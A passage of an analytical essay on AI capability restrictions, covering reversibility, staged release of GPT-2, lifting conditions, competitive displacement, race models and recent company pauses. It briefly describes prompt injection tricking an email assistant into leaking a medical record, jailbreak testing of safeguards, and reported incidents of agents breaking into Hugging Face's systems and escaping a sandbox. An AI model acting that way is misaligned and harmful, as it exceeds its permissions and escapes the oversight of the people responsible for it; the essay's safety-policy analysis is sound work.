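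Logs can't show how much each blocked request mattered. They also become misleading once a restriction is in place, because people stop attempting tasks they know will fail. To avoid this problem, Oh and colleagues asked participants to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a language model. A developer could ask a few dozen users to do the same during a trial. Their entries would help show whether a blocked request caused a minor annoyance or a missed deadline.

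A developer can estimate how much work people lose to a cap by applying it to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with everyone else. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes a large experiment in which companies gave randomly selected workers access to Microsoft's assistant and compared several months of activity records. The researchers estimated the average effect on everyone with access and, separately, the effect on regular users. Both estimates are just as important for a cap, because the average loss can be small even when the people who used the function lose a lot.

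The trial should last at least several weeks, since the studies of Italy had different results after four days and four weeks. To detect a fall in completed tasks from 90% to 89% with reasonable confidence, a developer would need roughly 14,000 users in each group, counting one task per user. Fewer are enough if the trial includes only regular users of the function. Where colleagues work closely together, the developer should assign whole teams to the same group, because one person with access can do the blocked task for everyone else.

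Exemptions reduce the burden on users and help developers measure it. A developer can let people apply for the missing function and record who applies, why, and how long they wait. If half of a hospital's staff need an exemption, the restriction is too broad for hospitals. A small number of applications doesn't prove that the burden is low, because some people won't know they can apply or won't have time. When Anthropic had to shut down Fable 5 in June, security teams lost access and had no exemption to apply for, so nobody could have measured the burden by counting requests.

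If the possible harm is severe, a trial that leaves most users unprotected is unacceptable, so the developer should impose the cap on everyone first and then restore the function for a small, closely monitored group. Comparing that group with the other users still gives an estimate of what users lose because of the cap.

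## Can the restriction be lifted later, and can the harm be undone?

A developer can usually restore a function it has switched off, but it can't take back published weights, recover leaked data or reverse a death. When tests may soon show whether a function is safe, that difference is a good reason to restrict first and release later. The reason is much weaker if nobody runs the tests, or if nobody has decided what result would end the restriction.

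### Two kinds of reversibility

A developer who blocks an email assistant from sending mail can turn sending on later, and users will have lost some time. If the assistant can send mail and a stranger tricks it into sending out a medical record, the developer can turn sending off, but the recipient will still know what was in the record. The developer therefore has to ask separately whether the decision can be reversed and whether the harm it leads to can be undone.

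| Decision | Can the developer reverse it? | What remains afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a tool | Yes, often within hours | Work that users could not do in the meantime |
| Filter a subject out of the training data | Only with further training | Help that the model could not give |
| Offer a model through the company's own service | Yes, by closing access | Whatever users have already done with it |
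| Publish a model's weights | No | Every copy that anyone has downloaded |

A company can close its own service quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company announced the same day that it was removing access for all users. But a company can reverse hosted access only while the weights stay secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper on release methods, describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and intended to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

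A developer can sometimes make the harm easier to undo instead of removing the function. An email assistant could move deleted mail to a trash folder and hold each outgoing message for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it. A similar setting in Anthropic's Claude Cowork lets the agent read and change files in a shared folder but not delete them, though it may still be able to overwrite them. Such measures help only if someone notices the mistake in time.

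### The value of waiting

Economists have a way to calculate the value of keeping a decision open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that could not be restored once developed. If people may later learn how valuable the untouched land is, preserving it for now has extra value because they can still develop it afterward. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and says it arises when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

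Suppose an AI product would earn 10 in each of two periods, but has a 10% chance of being harmful and doing damage worth 150. Tests during the first period would show whether it is harmful.

| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if harmful (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to stop the harm | 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 5 |
| Wait one period, then release only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
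| Release now, and withdraw after a third of the harm | 20 | 10 − 50 = −40 | 14 |

Waiting is better than an irreversible release, even though the product is probably safe. A release that the developer can withdraw is better still, because it earns money in the first period and avoids most of the damage. With these payoffs, waiting beats an irreversible release once the chance of harm exceeds about 7%, but it beats a release the developer can withdraw only if that chance exceeds 20%.

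All of this assumes that the developer learns something by waiting. If nobody runs the tests, a developer who waits one period and then releases loses 5 on average, and one who never releases gains nothing. Releasing at once would be better than either, with an average gain of 5. If the tests miss a share *m* of harmful products, waiting is worth 9 − 14*m*, so it is better than an irreversible release as long as the tests miss less than about 29%. That threshold is too lenient for a possible catastrophe, because the damage would be far greater than 150.

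Withdrawing a model also helps only if it happens in time to prevent harm. A company may be able to stop a spam campaign after a third of the damage, but a single answer that completes a recipe for a weapon may do all the damage at once. For that kind of harm, hosting a model is not much more reversible than publishing it.

Delay can do irreversible harm too. If a model could find a flaw in hospital software before criminals do, a patient might die because the developer waited to release it. In the example, releasing at once is the better choice if waiting causes additional harm worth more than 4.

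### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a language model it feared people would misuse. It published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. According to OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between releases left time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI couldn't take back a version once it was published, but it could still withhold the next one.

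During those nine months, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University surveyed people, who gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. Another partner, a terrorism research center, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

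Much of this did not depend on public release, because the partners could study the full model while it was still private. The public stages added a chance to watch for misuse. That evidence was weaker than it looked, because seeing little misuse of one model over three months is a poor guide to what people will do with a stronger one.

OpenAI had also not decided in advance what would count as a reason to stop. In August, it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan. It reported that people found GPT-2's text almost as convincing as real newspaper articles, and that such results made it more cautious. In November, it found the full model's text slightly more convincing than the previous version's, and it released the full model partly because the increase was small. A developer that compares each version only with the previous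 one can approve many small increases without ever judging their total.

In August, OpenAI thought that a usable detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for use on its own. Releasing the model broke no promise, because OpenAI had never made good detection a condition of release, but this also meant that no detection result could have blocked the release.

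The restriction was also losing its purpose by then. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. Others released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

Opinions at the time were mixed. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had adopted a staged release for its model Grover. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start creating them.

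Later work has mostly treated staged release as more important than GPT-2 itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during staged releases, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that some researchers still recommend staging despite the debate over GPT-2. Clark's argument has held up, since developers now routinely give a new model to a small group first. Delaying GPT-2 probably prevented little harm, but it also had few drawbacks.

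### The conditions developers have set

Developers have said what would lead them to relax several current limits, but few of the conditions are easy to test.

| Limit | Condition for relaxing it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Rule of Two for agents (October 2025) | Research makes it possible to "reliably detect and refuse prompt injection" | Attack success rates, if someone defines "reliably" |
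| OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels (February 2026) | OpenAI decides that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated" the risks | Very little, because OpenAI names no measure |
| Anthropic's limit on Mythos-level models (April 2026) | Defenders harden critical systems and safeguards mature | Repairs to critical software, and results of jailbreak tests |

Meta could make its condition a good one by specifying an attack success rate and how hard the attackers must try. The choice of attacker matters a great deal, as Gray Swan's two very different results for Claude Opus 5 showed.

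OpenAI puts warning labels on features that connect its products to the internet, such as network access for its coding agent. These labels don't restrict the features. The condition for removing a label is vague, and OpenAI alone decides when it is met, but if OpenAI removed a label by mistake, it could fairly easily restore it.

Anthropic's condition has two parts. The first could be measured by counting the serious flaws that defenders have repaired. By June 2026, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 such flaws, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking, disclosing and repairing them as the bottleneck. Counting the flaws found would therefore make the world's software look safer than it was.

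The second part concerns safeguards. In April, Anthropic said it needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" (quoted by Willison) and planned to try them first on a less dangerous model. On June 2, it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, it released Fable 5 and said the model's safeguards were robust enough.

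Anthropic published evidence for the decision. Outside testers in a bounty program had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Another partner tried harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. If discoveries come at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without a success is also consistent with an average of about one success every 330 hours. A well-funded criminal group could afford that much testing.

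One explanation for the sudden change is that Anthropic stopped insisting on precision. On June 2, it had said that safeguards must be strong and precise. The ones it released a week later were strong but, by its own account, stricter than ideal, and they sent most biology questions to a weaker model. That may have been a sensible compromise, but Anthropic had published no threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had improved or the standard had changed.

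The government did no better when it lifted its export controls on Fable 5. The clearest result was Anthropic's new classifier, which targets the technique in Amazon's report. Its success rate is easy to check, but it covers only that technique. Anthropic says government researchers tested the classifier and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which no test could confirm or refute.

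### How restrictions go wrong over time

Some restrictions outlast the reason for them, as GPT-2's did by a few months. Whoever lifts a restriction may be blamed if something goes wrong, while nobody gets blamed for leaving it in place. Complaints can correct this when a restriction annoys many customers, but they work less well when the affected group is small or has already moved to another product.

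Developers loosen other restrictions in response to demand before the defense is ready. Fable 5's classifiers are learned defenses rather than caps, but they faced the same kind of pressure. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted them. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in August and the cybersecurity safeguards in September.

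The biology change looks like a planned correction. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions at launch to avoid delaying the whole model by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it, and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research. The number of biology questions sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

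The cybersecurity change is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the next version would help users find software flaws, the ability that had led to the June shutdown, but would not write code that exploits them. Partly as a result, programmers could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Anthropic had a good argument for the change, because weaker models could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. But Anthropic had made the same argument in June, so the restriction had probably been unnecessary from the start.

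Anthropic's own use of agents is a more ambiguous case. The company writes that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It says this changed because better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, and because agents have become so useful that going without them would mean a large loss. The first reason suggests the old limit is no longer needed, but the second would apply even if training and safeguards had not improved.

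Judging which reason mattered more would require knowing the failure rate and the possible damage, both then and now. If failures became ten times rarer but each did twenty times the damage, the expected harm would double. Anthropic says the possible damage keeps growing but doesn't publish this comparison. Its later decision to block most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters suggests that it had allowed some access before its defenses were adequate.

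### What a good lifting condition contains

A developer should write the condition for lifting a restriction when it imposes the restriction, before it knows the test results or how much customers will complain. The condition should name the harm, a measurable threshold and the strength of attack that the defense must withstand. For an email assistant that can't send mail, the condition might be that skilled attackers, free to adapt their methods, fail in all of 3,000 varied test scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample, the developer could then be 95% confident that attacks succeed less than about 0.1% of the time.

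When the possible harm is severe, someone other than the developer should judge the test result. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors needn't fear losing it if they publish unflattering findings. The same board could decide whether a developer has met its condition for lifting a restriction. For a minor restriction, it would be enough for the developer to publish the test so that others can repeat it.

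The condition also needs a review date and a rule for what happens if the evidence is still unclear by then. If the harm would be mild and easy to repair, the restriction should lapse unless the developer can justify keeping it. If the harm would be severe and permanent, the restriction should stay until the tests are good enough, and the developer should have to explain the delay. Without a review date, a developer can keep waiting without learning anything, and that kind of waiting has no value in the two-period example.

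Finally, the developer should lift a restriction in steps that it can reverse. The email assistant could first send messages only for a small group of volunteers, and only to people they have written to before. The developer would state how many incidents would lead it to switch sending off again. Anthropic took a step of this kind with Mythos 5 in August 2026. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a specific result, such as a list of suggested repairs. More defenders benefit from the model's skill, but they can't ask it to write an attack, and Anthropic can still close the service.

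## Does competition defeat a restriction?

Developers often object that a restriction is pointless because their competitors don't impose it. This objection combines two claims. The restriction may not prevent harm, because people who want to do harm can get the missing capability from another system. Or the developer may be unable to sustain it, because customers leave for a less restricted product. An email assistant that can't send mail may protect its users well but lose them to competitors. Refusing to explain how to make a poison loses hardly any customers, but it achieves little if every other chatbot explains it.

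### The displacement share

The displacement share, *d*, is the fraction of harm prevented on the developer's own system that happens anyway through another available system. If a restriction prevents harm *H* on the developer's system, it reduces total harm by *H* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose a cap on one chatbot blocks 100 frauds. If 80 of the fraudsters switch to another chatbot and three-quarters of those succeed, 60 of the frauds happen anyway, so the displacement share is 60% and the cap has prevented 40. A substitute that is worse, slower or more expensive lowers the share.

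| Restriction | Where the harm could move | Likely displacement share |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot won't point out a software flaw that other models also find | Any of those models | Close to 100% |
| Only vetted users get the best model for finding flaws | Nowhere at first, then rival and open-weight models | Low, then rising |
| An email assistant can't send mail | A rival's assistant, if the user switches | Near zero if few users leave |

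The flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5 fit the first row.

The email assistant is different because a thief who plants instructions in a message needs an assistant with access to the victim's inbox. An unrestricted model from another company doesn't have that access. The thief might target people who use other assistants, but a mass mailing already reaches them, so the cap doesn't necessarily add to their risk.

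A cap that protects a product's own users prevents less harm if those users leave. If 10% of them move to an unrestricted rival and face the original risk there, the cap still prevents 90% of the harm, but if 60% move, it prevents only 40%. Users who find workarounds have the same effect. The developer therefore mainly needs to know how many users will accept the cap.

### Why rivals cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to show how competitors can end up taking risks that none of them wants. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model makes these assumptions:

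- Each team has a capability *x*, somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ* (mu).
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so the team's score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.
- A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if teams don't care who wins, and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

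Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader can spend its lead on safety, but if it chooses a level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader is secure only if the second amount is at least as large, which gives

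winner's safety = Δ / *e*, or 1 if that is smaller

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 20%, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 50%.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are usually closer together. More information also makes it more dangerous, since teams that know they are close cut safety the most. With *μ* and *e* both set to 1 and capabilities spread evenly, the model gives these averages:

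| Number of teams | Winner's safety if all capabilities are known | Winner's safety if no team knows any capability, even its own |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 20% |
| 10 | 9% | 10% |

Raising *μ* makes skill matter more than risk-taking and improves safety. Sharing the prize lowers *e*, which also improves safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study one way of sharing the prize, in which companies promise in advance to share extremely large profits.

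The model fits some restrictions much better than others. It assumes that every safety measure slows a team down, which is roughly true of delaying a training run. But OpenAI didn't have to slow its research to offer Lockdown Mode. The model also has a single winner, and each team chooses only once, while real companies sell competing products for years and can respond to one another.

Models in which firms choose repeatedly can give different results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance. The firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when the firms can't see each other's capabilities, which seems to contradict the table above. The results probably differ because a firm that chooses repeatedly has to see its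 rival's progress to know whether the rival is slowing down too.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from human participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who fell behind tended toward the unsafe choice. This suggests that companies losing the race are the most likely to abandon a restriction.

### When better safety technology adds risk

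In models of the trade-off between safety and performance, better safety technology can also lead developers to take more risk. Suppose a developer can work slowly, with a 30% chance of winning the race and a 4% chance that its winning system causes a disaster. Or it can work fast, with a 45% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If a safe win is worth 1 to the developer and a loss or a disaster is worth 0, working slowly is worth 0.30 × 0.96 = 0.288 and working fast is worth 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27, so the developer works slowly.

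Now suppose a new technique halves both risks. Working slowly is then worth 0.294 and working fast is worth 0.36, so the developer speeds up, and the chance that its winning system causes a disaster rises from 4% to 20%. In this example, the technique would have to remove more than 90% of the risk to make the winning system safer than it was before.

A better classifier could also backfire if it leads a company to release a much more dangerous model. Subsidies can backfire too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that helping a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but helping one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful.

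### What the companies have done

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds even if other developers did not. According to PC Gamer, it now promises safeguards, published safety evaluations and regular explanations of how it handles risks. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

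Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause makes sense when the displacement share is high, because the safeguard then prevents little harm. It would be a poor reason to drop a cap that protects OpenAI's own users, because a rival's lack of safeguards doesn't make those users any safer.

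Both companies still held back some work in 2026. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused model training after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a sandbox. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that this came "at a real competitive cost".

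On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to announce several delays. They differ in scope and terms, though some news reports treated them as a single six-week pause. The table draws on passages quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and on *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

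| What Anthropic holds back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers fell short of what more capable models need |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | During further testing | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of the next model (the first stage of training) | At least six weeks, from November to January | To secure the model's weights and improve its alignment |
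| Use of each new frontier-advancing model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | To limit how fast AI can speed up its own development |

The release pause restricts access to new models, so customers keep the ones they have. It applies to "general release", so limited releases to vetted organizations may still be possible. Amodei gave no end date and no score that the classifiers must reach.

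Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But investors didn't seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise doesn't support the idea that restraint always lowers a company's share price, but one morning's price is weak evidence, especially as rumors of an encryption breakthrough at the company had circulated over the weekend.

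Complaints about interruptions from Claude's safeguards suggest that customers may be less patient than shareholders. A company short of money could afford to lose far fewer customers.

### The race to the top

Amodei answers the race model by arguing that companies also compete to look responsible. In a "race to the top", one company shows that a safety practice is workable, and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies then, "almost without fail", become much more interested in the practice.

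This is plausible, and it probably works best for practices that are visible and easy to copy. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic therefore pulls its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. Mowshowitz considers even the best current practices far from adequate. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, which can't show whether the pull toward safety or the pull toward superintelligence is stronger.

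### Agreeing on a common limit

A shared limit lowers the displacement share because the other leading companies hold back the same capability. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have a developer pause certain work whenever its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told and would pause related work, and everyone would resume only after reaching safety thresholds. The simplest version is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

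OpenAI's position has moved in this direction. In June 2026, it said that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

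OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which falls as a model assigns higher probability to the words that come next in a text. Pretraining loss is the same kind of measure on a log scale. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but argued that perplexity is inadequate as a limit. He used OpenAI's own models to make the argument, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. The scores among them come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

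| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit that required pretraining loss to stay above 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. o3's advantage comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

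Kaplan also thinks that companies could raise the loss figure without making a model weaker, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

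Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could manipulate the measure. For example, a model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to catch anything so crude, though subtler cases might be hard to judge. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods they weren't allowed to use, creating an "overhang", so capabilities could jump if the limit ended or someone broke it. They still favor the proposal, because even a flawed limit would gain time and could be improved.

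### Legislation and its critics

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. In his November essay, he proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. Because these rules would bind every US developer, none would lose customers to a domestic rival by complying.

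Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports much of this but thinks it is far too weak. Using a model of AI progress, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, and a 60-to-90-day period would delay it by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that one company's delay may achieve little while the work around it continues.

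Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China, since safety may take many years, much longer than the US lead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that careful developers can make the risks very small, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. They disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take. A domestic slowdown might be enough for a year or two of work, but ten years of work would require an international agreement.

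Other critics think the proposals could do harm. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) reports that when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in July, the objections included regulatory capture (rules that serve the companies they are meant to control) and naivety about China. The Internet Governance Project (2026) considers the renewed calls for a pause potentially troublesome because leading developers and US national security agencies are growing closer. It cites an executive order that provides for classified tests and up to 30 days of confidential government access before a model's release.

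The concern about capture is serious, because a large company can afford a compliance department and a small one may not be able to. Overly strict rules can also reduce innovation. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) found that highly effective penalties can do this in a race model when the risk of disaster is already low. Both problems are smaller if the law covers only the most capable models and severe harms.

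### What a temporary lead buys

Without coordination, withholding a skill keeps it scarce only until another developer offers it. Other US companies are usually no more than a few months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, and in 2026 the gap is still measured in months. The gap may be wider for a particular skill, and running the largest open models takes expensive hardware. But a developer who expects a withheld skill to stay scarce for more than a year is probably too optimistic.

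If the harm would be spread evenly over two years and other systems become perfect substitutes after three months, the displacement share is 21/24, or about 88%. If they take six months, it is 75%.

That understates the benefit if defenders use the time well. Suppose they can repair 10% of the remaining software flaws each month. A three-month lead lets them fix 27% of the flaws before attackers get an equally good tool, and a six-month lead 47%. Those repairs still protect people after the lead ends. This was the best argument for restricting Claude Mythos Preview.

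A lead over competitors is less useful when there is nothing to repair before they catch up. Withholding help with a biological weapon for six months only delays the danger unless governments use that time to prepare, for example by improving disease surveillance. The delay may still be worth a lot, because even a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe can outweigh the lost revenue.

### Restrictions that don't need an agreement

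Restrictions that protect a product's own users survive competition best. A rival can't undo that protection, and it can attract customers who handle confidential material. Making such a restriction optional, as OpenAI did with Lockdown Mode, also avoids driving away customers who would find it a nuisance.

Restrictions can also survive competition when they are narrow and few customers notice them. Google and OpenAI lost little by limiting the features that Carlini and colleagues had used to steal part of a model. Each company was protecting its own secrets, which an attacker couldn't get from a competitor, so the displacement share was close to zero.

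A developer can also keep refusing help that rivals give, if the refusal has few downsides. Some people won't bother to switch, and the developer avoids taking part in the harm. The developer should not expect such a refusal to stop a determined person, or seriously burden honest users to maintain it.

Limits on the pace of AI development are much harder for one company to sustain alone. Everyone shares the benefit, but the company that slows down bears the burden, and its rivals can keep going. One company can still test a way to slow development, as Anthropic is doing with its 14-day waiting period, but a delay long enough to matter would require other leading developers to accept it too.

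## How can the choice be made in a given case?

A developer can compare the extra harm a cap would prevent with the extra value users would lose. The rule below combines the considerations from the earlier sections and is not an established standard. It works for frequent, moderate harms that a developer can measure, but not for catastrophes.

### Building the rule

Suppose a company's writing assistant can send text messages in bulk, which small businesses use to reach customers and fraudsters use to scam strangers. The company can screen the messages with a classifier or remove bulk sending.

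The first step is to estimate the expected harm under the classifier. If fraudsters make *A* attempts a year, a share p_L of those attempts succeed, and each success does harm *H*, the expected annual harm is A × p_L × H. With 10,000 attempts, a success rate of 0.5% and a loss of $50,000 per fraud, that is 50 frauds and $2.5 million a year.

Removing bulk sending won't stop every fraud, because a few people will send the assistant's messages one at a time. If the success rate under the cap, p_C, is 0.01%, one fraud a year still succeeds. The cap therefore prevents 49 frauds a year, or $2.45 million of harm.

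Multiplying by 1 − *s*, where *s* is the displacement share, leaves out the frauds that happen anyway through another company's service.

The last step is to subtract what honest users lose. Call their yearly loss U_C under the cap and U_L under the learned defense. U_L is rarely zero, because classifiers block some harmless messages. The cap is the better choice when

A (p_L − p_C) H (1 − s) > U_C − U_L

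If businesses lose $2.3 million a year without bulk sending and $0.3 million through the classifier's mistakes, the cap costs them $2 million more than the classifier. If none of the prevented frauds move to another service, the cap prevents $2.45 million of harm and is the right choice. If 60% of them move, it prevents only $0.98 million and is the wrong choice. The cap stops being worth its extra cost when more than about 18% of the frauds move.

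Displacement works differently when honest users switch services, because they get the missing function back. If 60% of the businesses moved to a rival and 60% of the risk moved with them, the prevented harm would fall to $0.98 million. The cap could still be right, because the users' extra loss would also fall, to $0.8 million plus the cost of switching.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, expects companies to vary the uncertain figures in such a calculation, especially when they use it to argue against a safety measure. In the fraud example, modest changes reverse the result. Each row below changes one figure, with no displacement unless noted.

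| Change to the example | Harm the cap prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.45 million | Cap |
| 60% of prevented frauds move elsewhere | $0.98 million | Learned defense |
| Each fraud costs $25,000 | $1.23 million | Learned defense |
| An overlooked route raises p_C to 0.2% | $1.5 million | Learned defense |

### Where the rule breaks down

The most likely mistake is to use a p_L measured without adaptive attacks. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 attempts come from people who study the classifier and get past it 90% of the time, as attackers did against most of the defenses Nasr and colleagues tested. Those attempts lead to 180 frauds, and the other 9,800 lead to 49. The true p_L is then 2.29% rather than 0.5%, and the cap prevents $4.56 million of harm even with 60% displacement. A developer that has tested only a fixed list of attacks doesn't know p_L, so it shouldn't use 0.5%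 in the formula.

The choice may also affect the number of attempts. Fraudsters who hear that a classifier is easy to fool will try more often, and they may give up on a service that can't send bulk messages. If so, the developer should estimate attempts separately for each option.

A catastrophic *H* causes a different problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, observes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity of the risk look infinite. With an infinite *H*, the rule would favor any cap that lowered the probability at all, whatever users lost, and would give no way to tell which of two caps was better.

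A very large but finite *H* at least allows a break-even calculation. Assuming no displacement, if a cap costs users $2 million a year and the feared catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage, the cap is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by more than one in 5,000. Nobody can reliably measure such a small change, but people can debate whether it is plausible.

Break-even analysis also helps when *H* is known only to fall within a range. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worthwhile even if nobody can say which values in that range are likely. In the fraud example without displacement, the cap breaks even when each fraud costs about $41,000. If the true figure is between $60,000 and $5 million,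 the company should impose the cap. If it could be as low as $10,000, this method doesn't settle whether to impose it.

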